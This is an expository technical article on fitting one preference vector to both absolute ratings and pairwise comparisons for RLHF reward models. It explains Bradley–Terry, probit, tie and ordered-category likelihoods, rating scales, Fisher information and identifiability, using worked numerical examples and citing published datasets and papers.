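# Learning one preference vector from absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons

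## Ratings, comparisons and the utility behind them

People mainly judge the output of AI systems by scoring a single response, with a thumbs-up, a number of stars or a mark out of 100, or by choosing the better of two responses. Statisticians can treat both kinds of judgment as noisy measurements of one hidden quantity, the utility of a response, and estimate it from all the judgments together. This idea is decades older than chatbots and is now also used to train them.

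That training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for steering a language model towards answers that people like. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that people have written. Next they sample several answers to the same prompt, ask annotators to judge them, and train a reward model on the judgements. The reward model is a second network, often a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single score. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its fine-tuned version, because unrestrained optimisation would exploit flaws in the reward model. The second stage exists partly because many people who could not write the ideal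 reply to a hard question can still tell which of two replies is better.

### How annotators answer

A rating is a judgement of one response on its own, and a comparison is a judgement of which of two responses is better. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF shows the interfaces used to collect both. The simplest is an up-or-down vote on a response, as in the research demos of the institute Ai2. Arena, a site that ranks models by public vote, shows two answers side by side, and an early version let voters choose a tie. Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-step scale from one response being much better to the other being much better. It had no middle step, so they had to pick one response as better. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides 6,858 comparison votes from Arena users who had asked two hidden models to build a website. The researchers removed all ties and kept only votes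 from people who had spent between one and ten minutes trying the sites.

A Likert scale is an ordered scale of graded answers. Researchers use the term for both one-to-five scores and graded comparisons, so readers can't tell from the term alone which kind of judgement it refers to.

Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps the ratings only as supplementary data. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) describes this as arguably a missed opportunity, since ratings are much more abundant than comparisons in most applications.

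Little public data includes both ratings and comparisons. The clearest example is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which published the comparisons that went with the ratings first released in *HelpSteer2* (2024). Annotators saw a prompt and two responses. They first scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on a five-point scale, which runs from 0 to 4 in *HelpSteer2*. Then they chose the better response and said whether it was slightly, plainly or much better. They could also reject both as invalid, but they could not declare a tie.

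Three to five annotators did most tasks. The team kept the three comparisons that agreed best and dropped the tenth of tasks where even those three differed too much. In the remaining tasks, the comparisons closely tracked the difference in helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-step score is evidently too coarse to capture some differences that people can see. Annotators saw both responses while scoring each one, so the ratings are not quite judgements in isolation.

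*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings and comparisons in separate tasks. Its dataset, Infinity-Chat, consists of open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Each of 750 responses received 25 scores from 1 to 5, and each of 500 pairs received 25 comparisons, in which the annotator also marked the preference as strong or weak. The resulting 31,250 answers cover enough people per item to show how often they disagree.

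PRISM contains only ratings, although comparisons can be derived from them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk with chatbots and rate up to four responses to their opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each position as a number from 1 to 100 and hid the number so that it would not anchor later scores. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings partly because scores can be converted into a ranking but not the reverse. They concede that the slider takes more mental effort and that one person's scores are hard to compare with another's. Liu and colleagues use PRISM as a running example of comparison data, but each comparison is only the sign of the difference between two slider positions. A model fitted to both the scores and the derived comparisons would therefore count the same evidence twice.

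*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 samples. For each one, three to five annotators chose from the same seven options and explained their choice in a sentence or two, but they gave no separate scores.

### One vector, two kinds of row

An example with two prompts and four responses shows how ratings and comparisons relate. Responses A and B answer a question from PRISM about who the president of South Africa is. A is GPT-4's reply, which correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the reader to check a current source. B, from an older model, is just "Jacob Zuma". Responses C and D are two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, an example from the start of Lambert's lecture. Annotators can rate all four responses, but they compare only responses to the same prompt, A with B and C with D.

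The utility $u_i$ is the hidden number that measures how good response $i$ is to the person or group whose preferences the developers want to learn. Every model of this family assumes that people's judgements reduce to one such number. That assumption is open to doubt, and Lambert thinks people's judgements break nearly all the axioms that would guarantee it.

The feature vector $x_i$ is a list of numbers that describes response $i$ together with its prompt. The preference vector $w$ holds one weight per feature, and the weighted sum is the utility:

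$$u_i = x_i \cdot w$$

For example, a response might have two features: whether its facts are right (1 or 0) and its length in tens of words. A is correct and has 33 words, so $x_A = (1, 3.3)$. B is wrong and has two words, so $x_B = (0, 0.2)$. Someone who cares about facts and slightly dislikes length might have $w = (2, -0.1)$, which gives A a utility of 1.67 and B a utility of −0.02.

Reward models do the same with learned rather than hand-picked features. The feature vector is the language model's internal summary of the prompt and response, and a final layer multiplies it by a vector of weights. For LLaMA 7B, the feature vector has 4,096 entries, according to a table by Liu and colleagues. At the other extreme, each response can have its own indicator feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others. Then $w$ is the list of utilities $(u_A, u_B, u_C, u_D)$.

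To get from utilities to what an annotator will actually answer, one needs a generalised linear model, which has three parts:

- The *linear predictor* is the weighted sum on which the answer depends.
- The *link function* connects that sum with the expected answer. The sum can take any value, while the chance of a thumbs-up must stay between 0 and 1, so the curve that joins them is S-shaped.
- The *distribution* describes how single answers scatter around the expected one. A thumbs-up behaves like the toss of a weighted coin, and a slider score might scatter in a bell curve.

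Ordinary linear regression is the special case in which the link is a straight line and the errors are normally distributed. Star scores need a small extension with several cut-points, which are the utility levels at which a rater moves from one category to the next.

The list of numbers that multiplies $w$ in the linear predictor is the design row of a judgement. The central idea of the whole subject fits in two lines:

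- rating of $i$: row $x_i$, linear predictor $x_i \cdot w = u_i$
- comparison of $i$ with $j$: row $x_i - x_j$, linear predictor $(x_i - x_j) \cdot w = u_i - u_j$

In the presidential example the comparison of A with B has the row $(1, 3.1)$, and multiplying it by $w$ gives 1.69, exactly the gap between the two utilities. With indicator features the rows are easier still to read:

| Judgement | A | B | C | D | Linear predictor |
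|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $u_A$ |
| Rating of C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $u_C$ |
| Comparison of A with B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | $u_A - u_B$ |
| Comparison of C with D | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | $u_C - u_D$ |

Ratings and comparisons can have different link functions and different noise levels. A noise level is the spread of the random error in one kind of judgement, measured in units of utility. The rows for ratings and comparisons multiply the same preference vector $w$, so an analyst can stack them into one table and solve for $w$.

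The linear predictor in the rating rows should be $u_i$ plus an offset, because a thumbs-up depends on how far the response is above the level the rater considers acceptable. Fageot and colleagues treat a rating as a comparison between the response and a fictitious one at this neutral level, which they estimate along with $w$. In the table, this would be a fifth column, with −1 in every rating row and 0 in every comparison row.

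Because the answers share a vector, evidence about one response can change the estimate for another. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) work through an example with four items, A, B, C and D, which have separate utilities and can be compared in any pair. With only ratings, a rating of B changes only the estimate for B. If evaluators prefer A to B, C to D, and then B to C, the last comparison raises the estimate for A and lowers the estimate for D, although it involves neither item. A later rating of B then changes the estimates for A, C and D as well. In the chatbot setting, nobody compares B with C, so a link between the two prompts has to come from something else, such as features the responses share.

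### From Thurstone to reward models

Ratings and comparisons have separate roots in the psychology of measurement. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed a "law of comparative judgment", in which each object produces a fluctuating impression and a person picks the object whose impression is stronger at that moment. Rensis Likert introduced graded scales of agreement and disagreement in 1932. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that reward models commonly use for comparisons.

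In 1972, John Nelder and Robert Wedderburn unified regressions for measurements, counts and yes-or-no answers as generalised linear models, which one algorithm could fit. This left little reason in principle to analyse ratings and comparisons separately, but reward modelling still mostly used comparisons, from Christiano and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning in 2017 to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Fageot and colleagues, however, credit Ye and Doermann (2014) and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2019) with algorithms that combine noisy ratings and Bradley–Terry comparisons, and present their own model as essentially a generalisation of both.

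### Likelihood and Fisher information

Suppose ten people compare the two poems and seven prefer C. Each candidate $w$ implies a value of $u_C - u_D$, which the link function turns into a probability $p$ that a reader prefers C. The probability of getting these ten answers in this order is $p^7(1-p)^3$. As a function of $w$, this is the likelihood. A $w$ that gives the poems equal utility has $p = 0.5$ and a likelihood of about 0.0010. A $w$ that gives $p = 0.7$ has a likelihood of about 0.0022, the highest possible. Maximum likelihood means choosing the $w$ that makes the observed answers most probable.

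If other readers give C a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, each rating contributes a factor that depends on $u_C$, and the joint likelihood is the product of the factors from all the ratings and comparisons. This assumes that the errors in different answers are independent once $w$ is fixed. Analysts usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

The peak of the likelihood can be sharp or flat. A sharp peak means that even a small change in $w$ would make the answers much less probable, so the data pin $w$ down well. Fisher information is the expected sharpness that one answer contributes, or in plainer words how much the answer should narrow down the linear predictor on average. For a slider score with bell-curve errors and a noise level of 0.5 it is $1/0.5^2 = 4$. Informations from independent answers add, so ten such scores of one response give 40. The variance of the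 estimated utility is then 1/40, a typical error of about 0.16. (One divided by a variance is called the precision, here 40.)

A choice between two responses provides more information when it is harder to predict. If nearly everyone who knows the facts will prefer response A to response B, one more comparison of those two adds little. Comparing two closely matched poems adds more, because it is less clear which one people will choose.

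The design row determines which part of $w$ an answer helps to estimate. An answer with row $z$ and Fisher information $I$ adds $I\,zz^{\top}$ to the information matrix for $w$. With indicator features, a comparison of C with D gives information about $u_C - u_D$ but none about $u_C + u_D$, however many people make it. A rating of C gives information about $u_C$ itself, up to the offset.

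## Choosing a likelihood for each kind of answer

Suppose poem C is one unit of utility better than poem D. Most readers who compare them will choose C, but some will choose D. Readers who rate them with stars might give C four and D three, or give both five if both are very good. The utilities are the same in both formats, but a different curve connects them to the answers in each. Choosing the wrong curve for one format leads to wrong utilities, and because all the data share one preference vector, the error also affects estimates based on the other format.

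### Two derivations of a choice

In Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, the fluctuating impression of response $i$ is its utility plus a random error. In the simplest version, Case V, the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation $s$ for every response. The reader prefers $i$ to $j$ when the difference between the two impressions is positive. That difference is also normal, with mean $u_i - u_j$ and variance $s^2 + s^2 = 2s^2$, so

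$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Statisticians call this the probit form.

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from the same story with a different error. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve that approximates the largest of many random draws. At unit scale, a Gumbel error falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $d$ for the gap $u_i - u_j$. If the error on $i$ happens to be $t$, the reader prefers $i$ whenever the error on $j$ is below $t + d$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+d)})$. Averaging over all values of $t$, and then substituting $v = e^{-t}$, gives

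$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\!\big(-e^{-t}(1+e^{-d})\big)\,dt = \int_0^\infty e^{-v(1+e^{-d})}\,dv = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The last expression is the logistic function, $\sigma(d)$. The curve is symmetrical because the skew of the two errors cancels in the difference. When the gap is 1, the better response gets 73% of the votes.

To see how close the two curves are, put them on a common scale. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, choose the unit so that a gap of 1 means 75% of people prefer the better item. With both curves fixed at that point, the better response wins this often:

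| Gap | Probit | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 99.96% | 99.6% |

Telling 91.1% from 90% would take thousands of votes on a single pair. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the differences minor and the choice a matter of preference, which is fair for closely matched items. But at a gap of 5, the worse response wins about once in 2,700 votes under the probit curve and once in 244 under the logistic curve. One careless click on a lopsided pair therefore shifts the estimates more under the probit form. Annotators of chatbot answers see many such pairs, such as a right answer next to a wrong one, so the logistic form is the safer default. Neither curve accounts for an annotator who clicks at random, since both approach 100% as the gap grows.

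Both curves are also nearly flat at large gaps, which makes the gap hard to estimate when everyone agrees. The probit curve gives a gap of 1.08 units if 23 of 30 people prefer one image, but an infinite gap if all 30 do. When Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated experiments with items two units apart, unanimous pairs pushed the estimated scores too far apart on average, and discarding those pairs left the scores too close together. A prior that made very large gaps unlikely reduced the bias. They also advise experimenters to compare items that are similar enough for people to disagree about them.

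### Ties

Neither formula gives a tie any probability. Analysts often drop the ties, as *Interaction-as-a-Judge* did with the Arena votes. Another common fix is to count each tie as half a vote for either side. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated this with observers who declared no preference when the difference they perceived was below a threshold that varied around 0.7 units. The confidence intervals shrank, but the estimated gaps were always too small, because people who would have leaned towards the better item if pressed were counted as evenly divided. They recommend offering no tie option unless the analyst models ties explicitly.

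Two models from around 1970 do that. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set out the reasoning behind both. Rao and Kupper argued that a judge whose perception is not sharp enough will declare a tie whenever the difference that he or she notices is smaller than some threshold $\alpha$. This shifts the logistic curve:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

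The remaining probability goes to ties. Davidson started from a principle of Duncan Luce's, under which the odds of $i$ winning rather than $j$ should be $e^d$ whether or not a tie is possible. His model gives a weight of $e^{d/2}$ to $i$ winning, $e^{-d/2}$ to $j$ winning and $2\nu$ to a tie, then divides each weight by their sum to get a probability. A larger $\nu$ makes ties more likely.

Chen and colleagues set both models so that evenly matched items tie half the time, which requires $\alpha = \log 3$ and $\nu = 1$. At a gap of 2 the models then disagree:

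| Model | $i$ wins | Tie | $j$ wins | Odds among decided votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 71% | 25% | 4% | 16 to 1 |
| Davidson | 53% | 39% | 7% | 7 to 1 |

In Rao and Kupper's model, the tie button mostly removes close calls, so the remaining votes are more lopsided than they would be without it. In Davidson's model, the button doesn't change the odds among the remaining votes. An experimenter could test which model is right by showing the same pairs to one group with a tie button and to another without it. Rao and Kupper's model seems more plausible for people reading two chatbot answers, but that is a guess until someone runs the experiment.

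Chen and colleagues used the two models in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one side labelled the winner, made translations and summaries worse. The versions with an explicit tie outcome could train on the same pairs without that loss. The researchers identified these ties from automatic scores, not from people declaring them. For translation, they sampled 32 outputs per sentence and treated the two with the closest quality scores as a tie. For summaries, they used the pairs that a first DPO model scored most alike. The experiment supports modelling known ties but gives no evidence about when people press a tie button.

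### "Slightly better" and "much better"

A graded comparison can use the same idea with more thresholds. Number the possible answers in order, from "the second is much better" up to "the first is much better", and put a cut-point $c_k$ on the gap between each answer and the next. The ordered logit model is then

$$P(\text{answer} \le k) = \sigma(c_k - d)$$

The probability of each answer is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative probabilities. For example, with four options, cut-points at −2, 0 and 2, and poem C one unit better than poem D, the model gives 27% for "C much better", 46% for "C slightly better", 22% for "D slightly better" and 5% for "D much better". The first two add up to 73%, the Bradley–Terry probability that C is preferred, because the model reduces to Bradley–Terry when the grades on each side are merged.

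Reward-model developers have mostly not worked this way. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three shortcuts, each of which alters the Bradley–Terry loss, the negative log-likelihood that training makes as small as possible:

- The Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the gap before computing the loss. In one version the margin was 3 for "significantly better", then 2, 1 and 0 for weaker grades.
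- The HelpSteer2 work multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the strength of the preference.
- Other developers replaced the label "won" by a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these includes a model of how people choose a grade, and that developers have to set the numbers by hand. A more concrete fault of the first two is that the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even when the annotator answered "slightly better". In the ordered logit model, that answer is evidence against both a very large gap and a negative one.

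The third shortcut has a better defence. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat a graded answer as an estimate of the share of the population that would prefer the first response, so a five-step scale becomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They assume only that the answers average out to the true share, whichever scale annotators use. To make this more likely, they propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

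If the assumption holds, labels on finer scales are less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A. Two-way labels equal 1 in 80% of cases and 0 otherwise, so their variance is 0.16. If annotators can also answer "same", labels that equal 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40% have the same average but a variance of 0.06. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this benefit. They also trained reward models on two-way, three-level and five-level labels and on the underlying probabilities. Finer labels gave higher accuracy, both on data like the training set and on other data. Including some ties also helped. They contrast this with the Llama 3 team, who collected four grades, merged the top two and discarded the rest.

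Soft labels and ordered logit both use one number for how large a difference feels and how consistently people notice it, although these are separate things. Suppose two replies are identical except that B has a spelling mistake. Perhaps 95% of people would choose A, and nearly all of them would call it slightly better. A soft label of 0.75 then pulls the gap to 1.1, while the votes alone would put it at 2.9. Ordered logit only partly avoids this problem, because it assumes the same spread of answers around every gap and so can't easily explain a pair for which everybody answers "slightly better".

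Afsharrad and colleagues tested the ordered model by training three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and scoring them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Their best version forces the cut-points to be symmetrical, so that swapping the two responses only reverses the answer. It had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. They call the gains consistent, which is too generous. With Zephyr-7B on HelpSteer2, soft labels scored 0.807 on RewardBench and the ordered model scored 0.768.

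The evidence for the ordered model is stronger when it comes to predicting grades. On 448 held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives about 85% for the second figure.) When the researchers trained a reward model with one of the shortcuts and fitted cut-points to it afterwards, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. Learning the cut-points also made the method less sensitive to annotators with shifted standards. Moving the training labels by one grade hardly changed the RewardBench score.

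When annotators give no grades, other signals may show how strong a preference was. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses either response times or the level of agreement between annotators. The theory behind using response times is that people decide faster when they care more. Because some people are quicker than others, the method ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as one annotator's answers. It then fits utility gaps that follow the ranking, with every gap in favour of the chosen response. For a group with a single comparison, this is exactly Bradley–Terry. The paper's evidence for using response times comes only from tests with invented utilities and simulated response times, in which the method matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data.

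### Three models for a rating

A rating needs its own likelihood, and the right one depends mainly on how many positions the scale has.

For a slider from 1 to 100, the simplest choice is a straight line with normal errors:

$$r = a \cdot u + b + \text{error}$$

The gain $a$ is the number of slider points the average score rises per unit of utility, and the offset $b$ is the average score of a response with zero utility. With $a = 15$ and $b = 50$, the correct reply about South Africa's president, with a utility of 1.67, should score about 75 on average, and the wrong one about 50. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points around their average, the noise level in units of utility is $12/15 = 0.8$. The model needs the gain because comparisons aren't measured in slider points. Annotators who use only the middle of the slider have a smaller gain, and generous annotators have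 a larger offset.

A thumbs-up is better modelled as a comparison with a hidden threshold. Goldberger and Rudi write the probability as

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = \Phi\big(\beta_0(u_i - \theta_0)\big), \qquad \beta_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_0^2}}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the utility at which approval and disapproval are equally likely. The formula comes from a unit of normal error built into the probit curve and a further error with variance $\sigma_0^2$, which add up to a total variance of $1 + \sigma_0^2$. The further error covers both misjudging the response and uncertainty about where the threshold lies. With $\theta_0 = 1$ and $\sigma_0 = 1$, the correct reply gets a thumbs-up from 68% of raters and the wrong one from 24%. Comparisons have the same form, with $u_j$ in place of $\theta_0$ and a separate $\beta_1$.

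Star ratings lie between these two cases. In the ordered-category model, which Peter McCullagh set out in general form in 1980, the rater forms a noisy impression of the response and reports the category it falls into. With normal errors of standard deviation 1 and cut-points $c_1$ to $c_4$, the chance of more than $k$ stars is $\Phi(u - c_k)$. This is the model for graded comparisons with the gap replaced by a utility. A thumbs-up is the special case with one cut-point, and a scale with very many evenly spaced cut-points comes close to the straight line.

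The cut-points need not be evenly spaced. Annotators may move readily from three stars to four but reserve five for something exceptional, which puts the last two cut-points far apart. If we instead fit a straight line to the numbers 1 to 5, we assume that every step is equal.

### What happens at the top of the scale

Many analysts treat star ratings as ordinary numbers and average them. Goldberger and Rudi, citing a 2018 paper by Liddell and Kruschke, describe the probit curve as the common alternative in models of human ratings. A worked example shows the problem with treating stars as ordinary numbers.

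Take five stars with cut-points at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and errors of standard deviation 1. The average number of stars is 1 plus the chances of passing each cut-point:

$$E[\text{stars}] = 1 + \Phi(u+1.5) + \Phi(u+0.5) + \Phi(u-0.5) + \Phi(u-1.5)$$

| Utility | Average stars | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.75 | 0.76 |
| 1.8 | 4.51 | 0.38 |
| 2.8 | 4.89 | 0.10 |
| 3.8 | 4.99 | 0.01 |

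Raising the utility from 0.8 to 1.8 adds about 0.76 stars. The same one-unit increase from 2.8 to 3.8 adds only about 0.10, because nearly everyone was already giving five. A team that judged by star ratings would therefore think such an improvement to an excellent model had achieved almost nothing.

Now suppose other annotators compare the responses in pairs. Under a logistic model with unit scale, the split of votes depends only on the gap between the two utilities. A gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of the votes, whether the utilities are 0.8 and 1.8 or 2.8 and 3.8. Comparisons saturate only at large gaps, so two excellent responses that differ a little are no harder to compare than two mediocre ones with the same gap.

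This matters when an analyst fits both kinds of answer together. In the middle of this star scale, one unit of utility corresponds to about 0.96 stars. A straight line with that slope would turn averages of 4.89 and 4.99 into utilities of about 1.96 and 2.07. The ratings would then imply a gap of 0.1 and a vote of 53% to 47%, while the actual comparisons split 73% to 27%. The straight line causes this mismatch, since both kinds of answer in this example come from the same utility, but the analyst might conclude that people want different things when they rate and when they compare.

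Averaging star ratings can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose response X has a utility of 2 and an error with standard deviation 1, while response Y has a utility of 2.3 and an error with standard deviation 2. X averages 4.62 stars and Y averages 4.36, even though Y has the higher utility, because Y's enthusiastic raters can't give more than five stars while its disappointed raters can give far fewer. If both utilities were 2, the averages would still differ by about 0.4 stars. An ordered-category model avoids this problem only if it lets the noise differ between responses. With a single noise level, it would also rank X first.

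The right likelihood removes the distortion but can't recover information that the scale never recorded. A single star rating has a Fisher information of about 0.88 at a utility of 0.8 and about 0.08 at 3.8, so it takes nearly twelve ratings at the higher utility to learn as much as from one at the lower. Fageot and colleagues expect a finer scale to have the same problem if users overuse the extremes. Repeated ratings make up for this in their simulations, but they doubt that one user could in practice give several independent ratings of the same item.

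### One formula for both formats

So far every format has had its own model. Fageot and colleagues put them all in one family in their model SCoRa, short for "scoring from comparisons and ratings". The probability of an answer $r$ is

$$p(r) \propto f(r)\,e^{r\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the linear predictor: $u_i - u_j$ for a comparison, and $u_i$ minus the neutral level for a rating. The function $f$, which they call the root law, is the distribution of answers when $\eta$ is zero, that is, when two responses are equally good or a rated response is exactly at the neutral level. As $\eta$ grows, the factor $e^{r\eta}$ shifts probability towards higher answers. Ratings and comparisons can have different root laws. The analyst describes how people answer in a neutral case, and the formula supplies the rest.

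The family comes from Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. To find the average answer, define

$$K(\eta) = \log \int f(r)\,e^{r\eta}\,dr$$

Dividing $f(r)e^{r\eta}$ by $e^{K(\eta)}$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating $K$ gives

$$K'(\eta) = \frac{\int r f(r)e^{r\eta}\,dr}{\int f(r)e^{r\eta}\,dr} = E[r]$$

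So the slope of $K$ is the average answer, and a second differentiation gives the variance. Three choices of $f$ show what this means.

For a **binary** answer, $r$ is +1 or −1, each with probability one half when $\eta = 0$. The integral becomes a sum, $(e^\eta + e^{-\eta})/2 = \cosh\eta$, so $K(\eta) = \log\cosh\eta$ and the average answer is $\tanh\eta$. The probability of +1 is $(1+\tanh\eta)/2 = \sigma(2\eta)$.

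Because of that factor of 2, a utility gap of 1 gives the higher-utility option 88% of the votes when answers are coded as +1 and −1, compared with 73% in the usual Bradley–Terry formula. The 2023 paper treats the two formulas as the same, but they match only after a change of scale, such as coding the answers as +½ and −½. This mistake is harmless when fitting comparisons alone, because it only halves all the utilities. If ratings were included in the same fit, it would put the two kinds of evidence on different scales.

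**Gaussian.** Let $f$ be a normal curve with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. Completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\frac{r^2}{2s^2} + r\eta = -\frac{(r - s^2\eta)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{s^2\eta^2}{2}$$

The answer is therefore normal with mean $s^2\eta$ and variance $s^2$, and $K(\eta) = s^2\eta^2/2$. (One proposition in the 2023 paper gives the mean as $s\eta$, but the paper's expression for $K$ leads to $s^2\eta$.) This is the straight-line rating model with the gain restricted to equal the error variance. The noise level in units of utility is $s/s^2 = 1/s$, so a wider root law means more precise answers. With $s = 2$, one unit of utility raises the mean answer by 4 points and the error has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the noise level is 0.5. Setting a large $s$ to represent careless raters would treat their answers as more precise, unless the answers were also rescaled.

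**Uniform.** Let every position of a slider from −1 to 1 be equally likely in a neutral case. Then

$$\int_{-1}^{1} \tfrac{1}{2}e^{r\eta}\,dr = \frac{\sinh\eta}{\eta}, \qquad E[r] = \coth\eta - \frac{1}{\eta}$$

The average starts off at about $\eta/3$ and bends towards 1 as $\eta$ grows, so saturation is built in:

| $\eta$ | Binary | Uniform | Gaussian, $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 1 |
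| 2 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.75 | 4 |

Other comparison formats fall between a binary choice and a continuous slider. With three equally likely answers, −1, 0 and 1, the model gives a tie the weight 1 against $e^\eta$ and $e^{-\eta}$ for the two sides, which is Davidson's tie model with $\nu = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and, again, a doubled gap. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers judge which of two videos should be recommended more, uses a comparison scale with 21 steps. In simulations with 500 items, Fageot and colleagues found that the error in the estimated scores fell as the number of steps grew, and approached the error for a continuous slider. Real people may not use every step consistently, as the simulated judges did.

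The family's main advantage is that the fitting problem is well behaved for any suitable root law. However, the analyst has to choose $f$ beforehand, whereas an ordered-category model estimates its cut-points from the answers. If raters rarely give one or two stars even to a neutral response, an analyst who chooses a root law with equal chances for all five ratings will misinterpret their answers.

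Using the wrong root law does not always make the estimates much worse. Fageot and colleagues generated ratings and comparisons from the uniform model and fitted them with the Gaussian one, and the estimated scores correlated with the true ones almost as well as when the models matched. But the true utilities in that test came from a standard normal distribution, so few reached the range where the uniform curve bends sharply, and correlation is unaffected by errors of scale. The result is therefore reassuring for ranking ordinary responses, but much less so for measuring gaps among excellent ones or for combining two formats whose scales have to agree.

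### Matching the format to the model

For each kind of answer, the analyst can check the chosen likelihood by grouping judgements with similar predicted values and comparing the predicted answers with the real ones in each group.

| Answer format | Suitable likelihood | Sign of a bad fit |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the better response | Logistic or probit in the gap | Clear favourites lose more often than predicted |
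| Choice with a tie option | Rao–Kupper or Davidson | The odds among decided votes are wrong at large gaps |
| "Slightly / much better" | Ordered logit with cut-points on the gap | Annotators agree on "slightly better" more than the model allows |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Logistic or probit with a hidden threshold | Approval of the best responses levels off well below 100% |
| Stars | Ordered categories with learned cut-points | Real and predicted shares of five stars differ for the best responses |
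| Slider from 1 to 100 | Gaussian with gain and offset | Scores pile up at the ends and scatter less there |

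## Working out what each kind of data can identify

Different parameter values sometimes give exactly the same predictions, so a model can predict the answers in every format correctly even when the data don't determine all of its parameters. Data identify a parameter if changing its value always changes the probability of at least one answer, however the other parameters are adjusted. If the data don't identify a parameter, hiring more annotators won't help. Identifying it requires a different kind of judgement or an extra assumption, so it is best to check before collecting data, by looking for parameter changes that leave every probability the same.

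### Shift and scale

Comparison probabilities depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility doesn't change them. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero point, and this choice doesn't affect the differences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists two common choices, making the utilities sum to zero or setting one response's utility to zero.

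The unit of utility is also arbitrary. In Thurstone's model the probability depends on $(u_i - u_j)/(s\sqrt2)$, so doubling every utility and the noise level $s$ leaves it unchanged. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020), which fits ratings and comparisons of images together, sets $s$ to 1.048 to get the common unit in which a gap of 1 means that the higher-utility image gets 75% of the votes. The usual Bradley–Terry formula similarly fixes the unit by giving the logistic curve a scale of 1. Because these conventions measure gaps relative to noise, a group of annotators that yields a gap of 2 for some pair may simply be more consistent than a group that yields a gap of 1.

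Adding thumbs-up ratings does not remove this freedom. In the probit model of Goldberger and Rudi, the probabilities depend only on $\beta_0(u_i - \theta_0)$ for a rating and $\beta_1(u_i - u_j)$ for a comparison. For any positive $c$, they replace

$$(u,\ \theta_0,\ \beta_0,\ \beta_1) \quad\text{with}\quad (cu,\ c\theta_0,\ \beta_0/c,\ \beta_1/c)$$

and every probability stays the same. Earlier, the correct reply about South Africa's president had a utility of 1.67, which gave it a thumbs-up from 68% of raters when the threshold was 1 and $\beta_0$ was 0.71. With a utility of 3.34, a threshold of 2 and a $\beta_0$ of 0.35, the share is still 68%. The unit of normal error built into the model doesn't settle the matter, because the further errors $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are unknown. It only rules out values of $c$ that would push $\beta_0$ or $\beta_1$ above 1.

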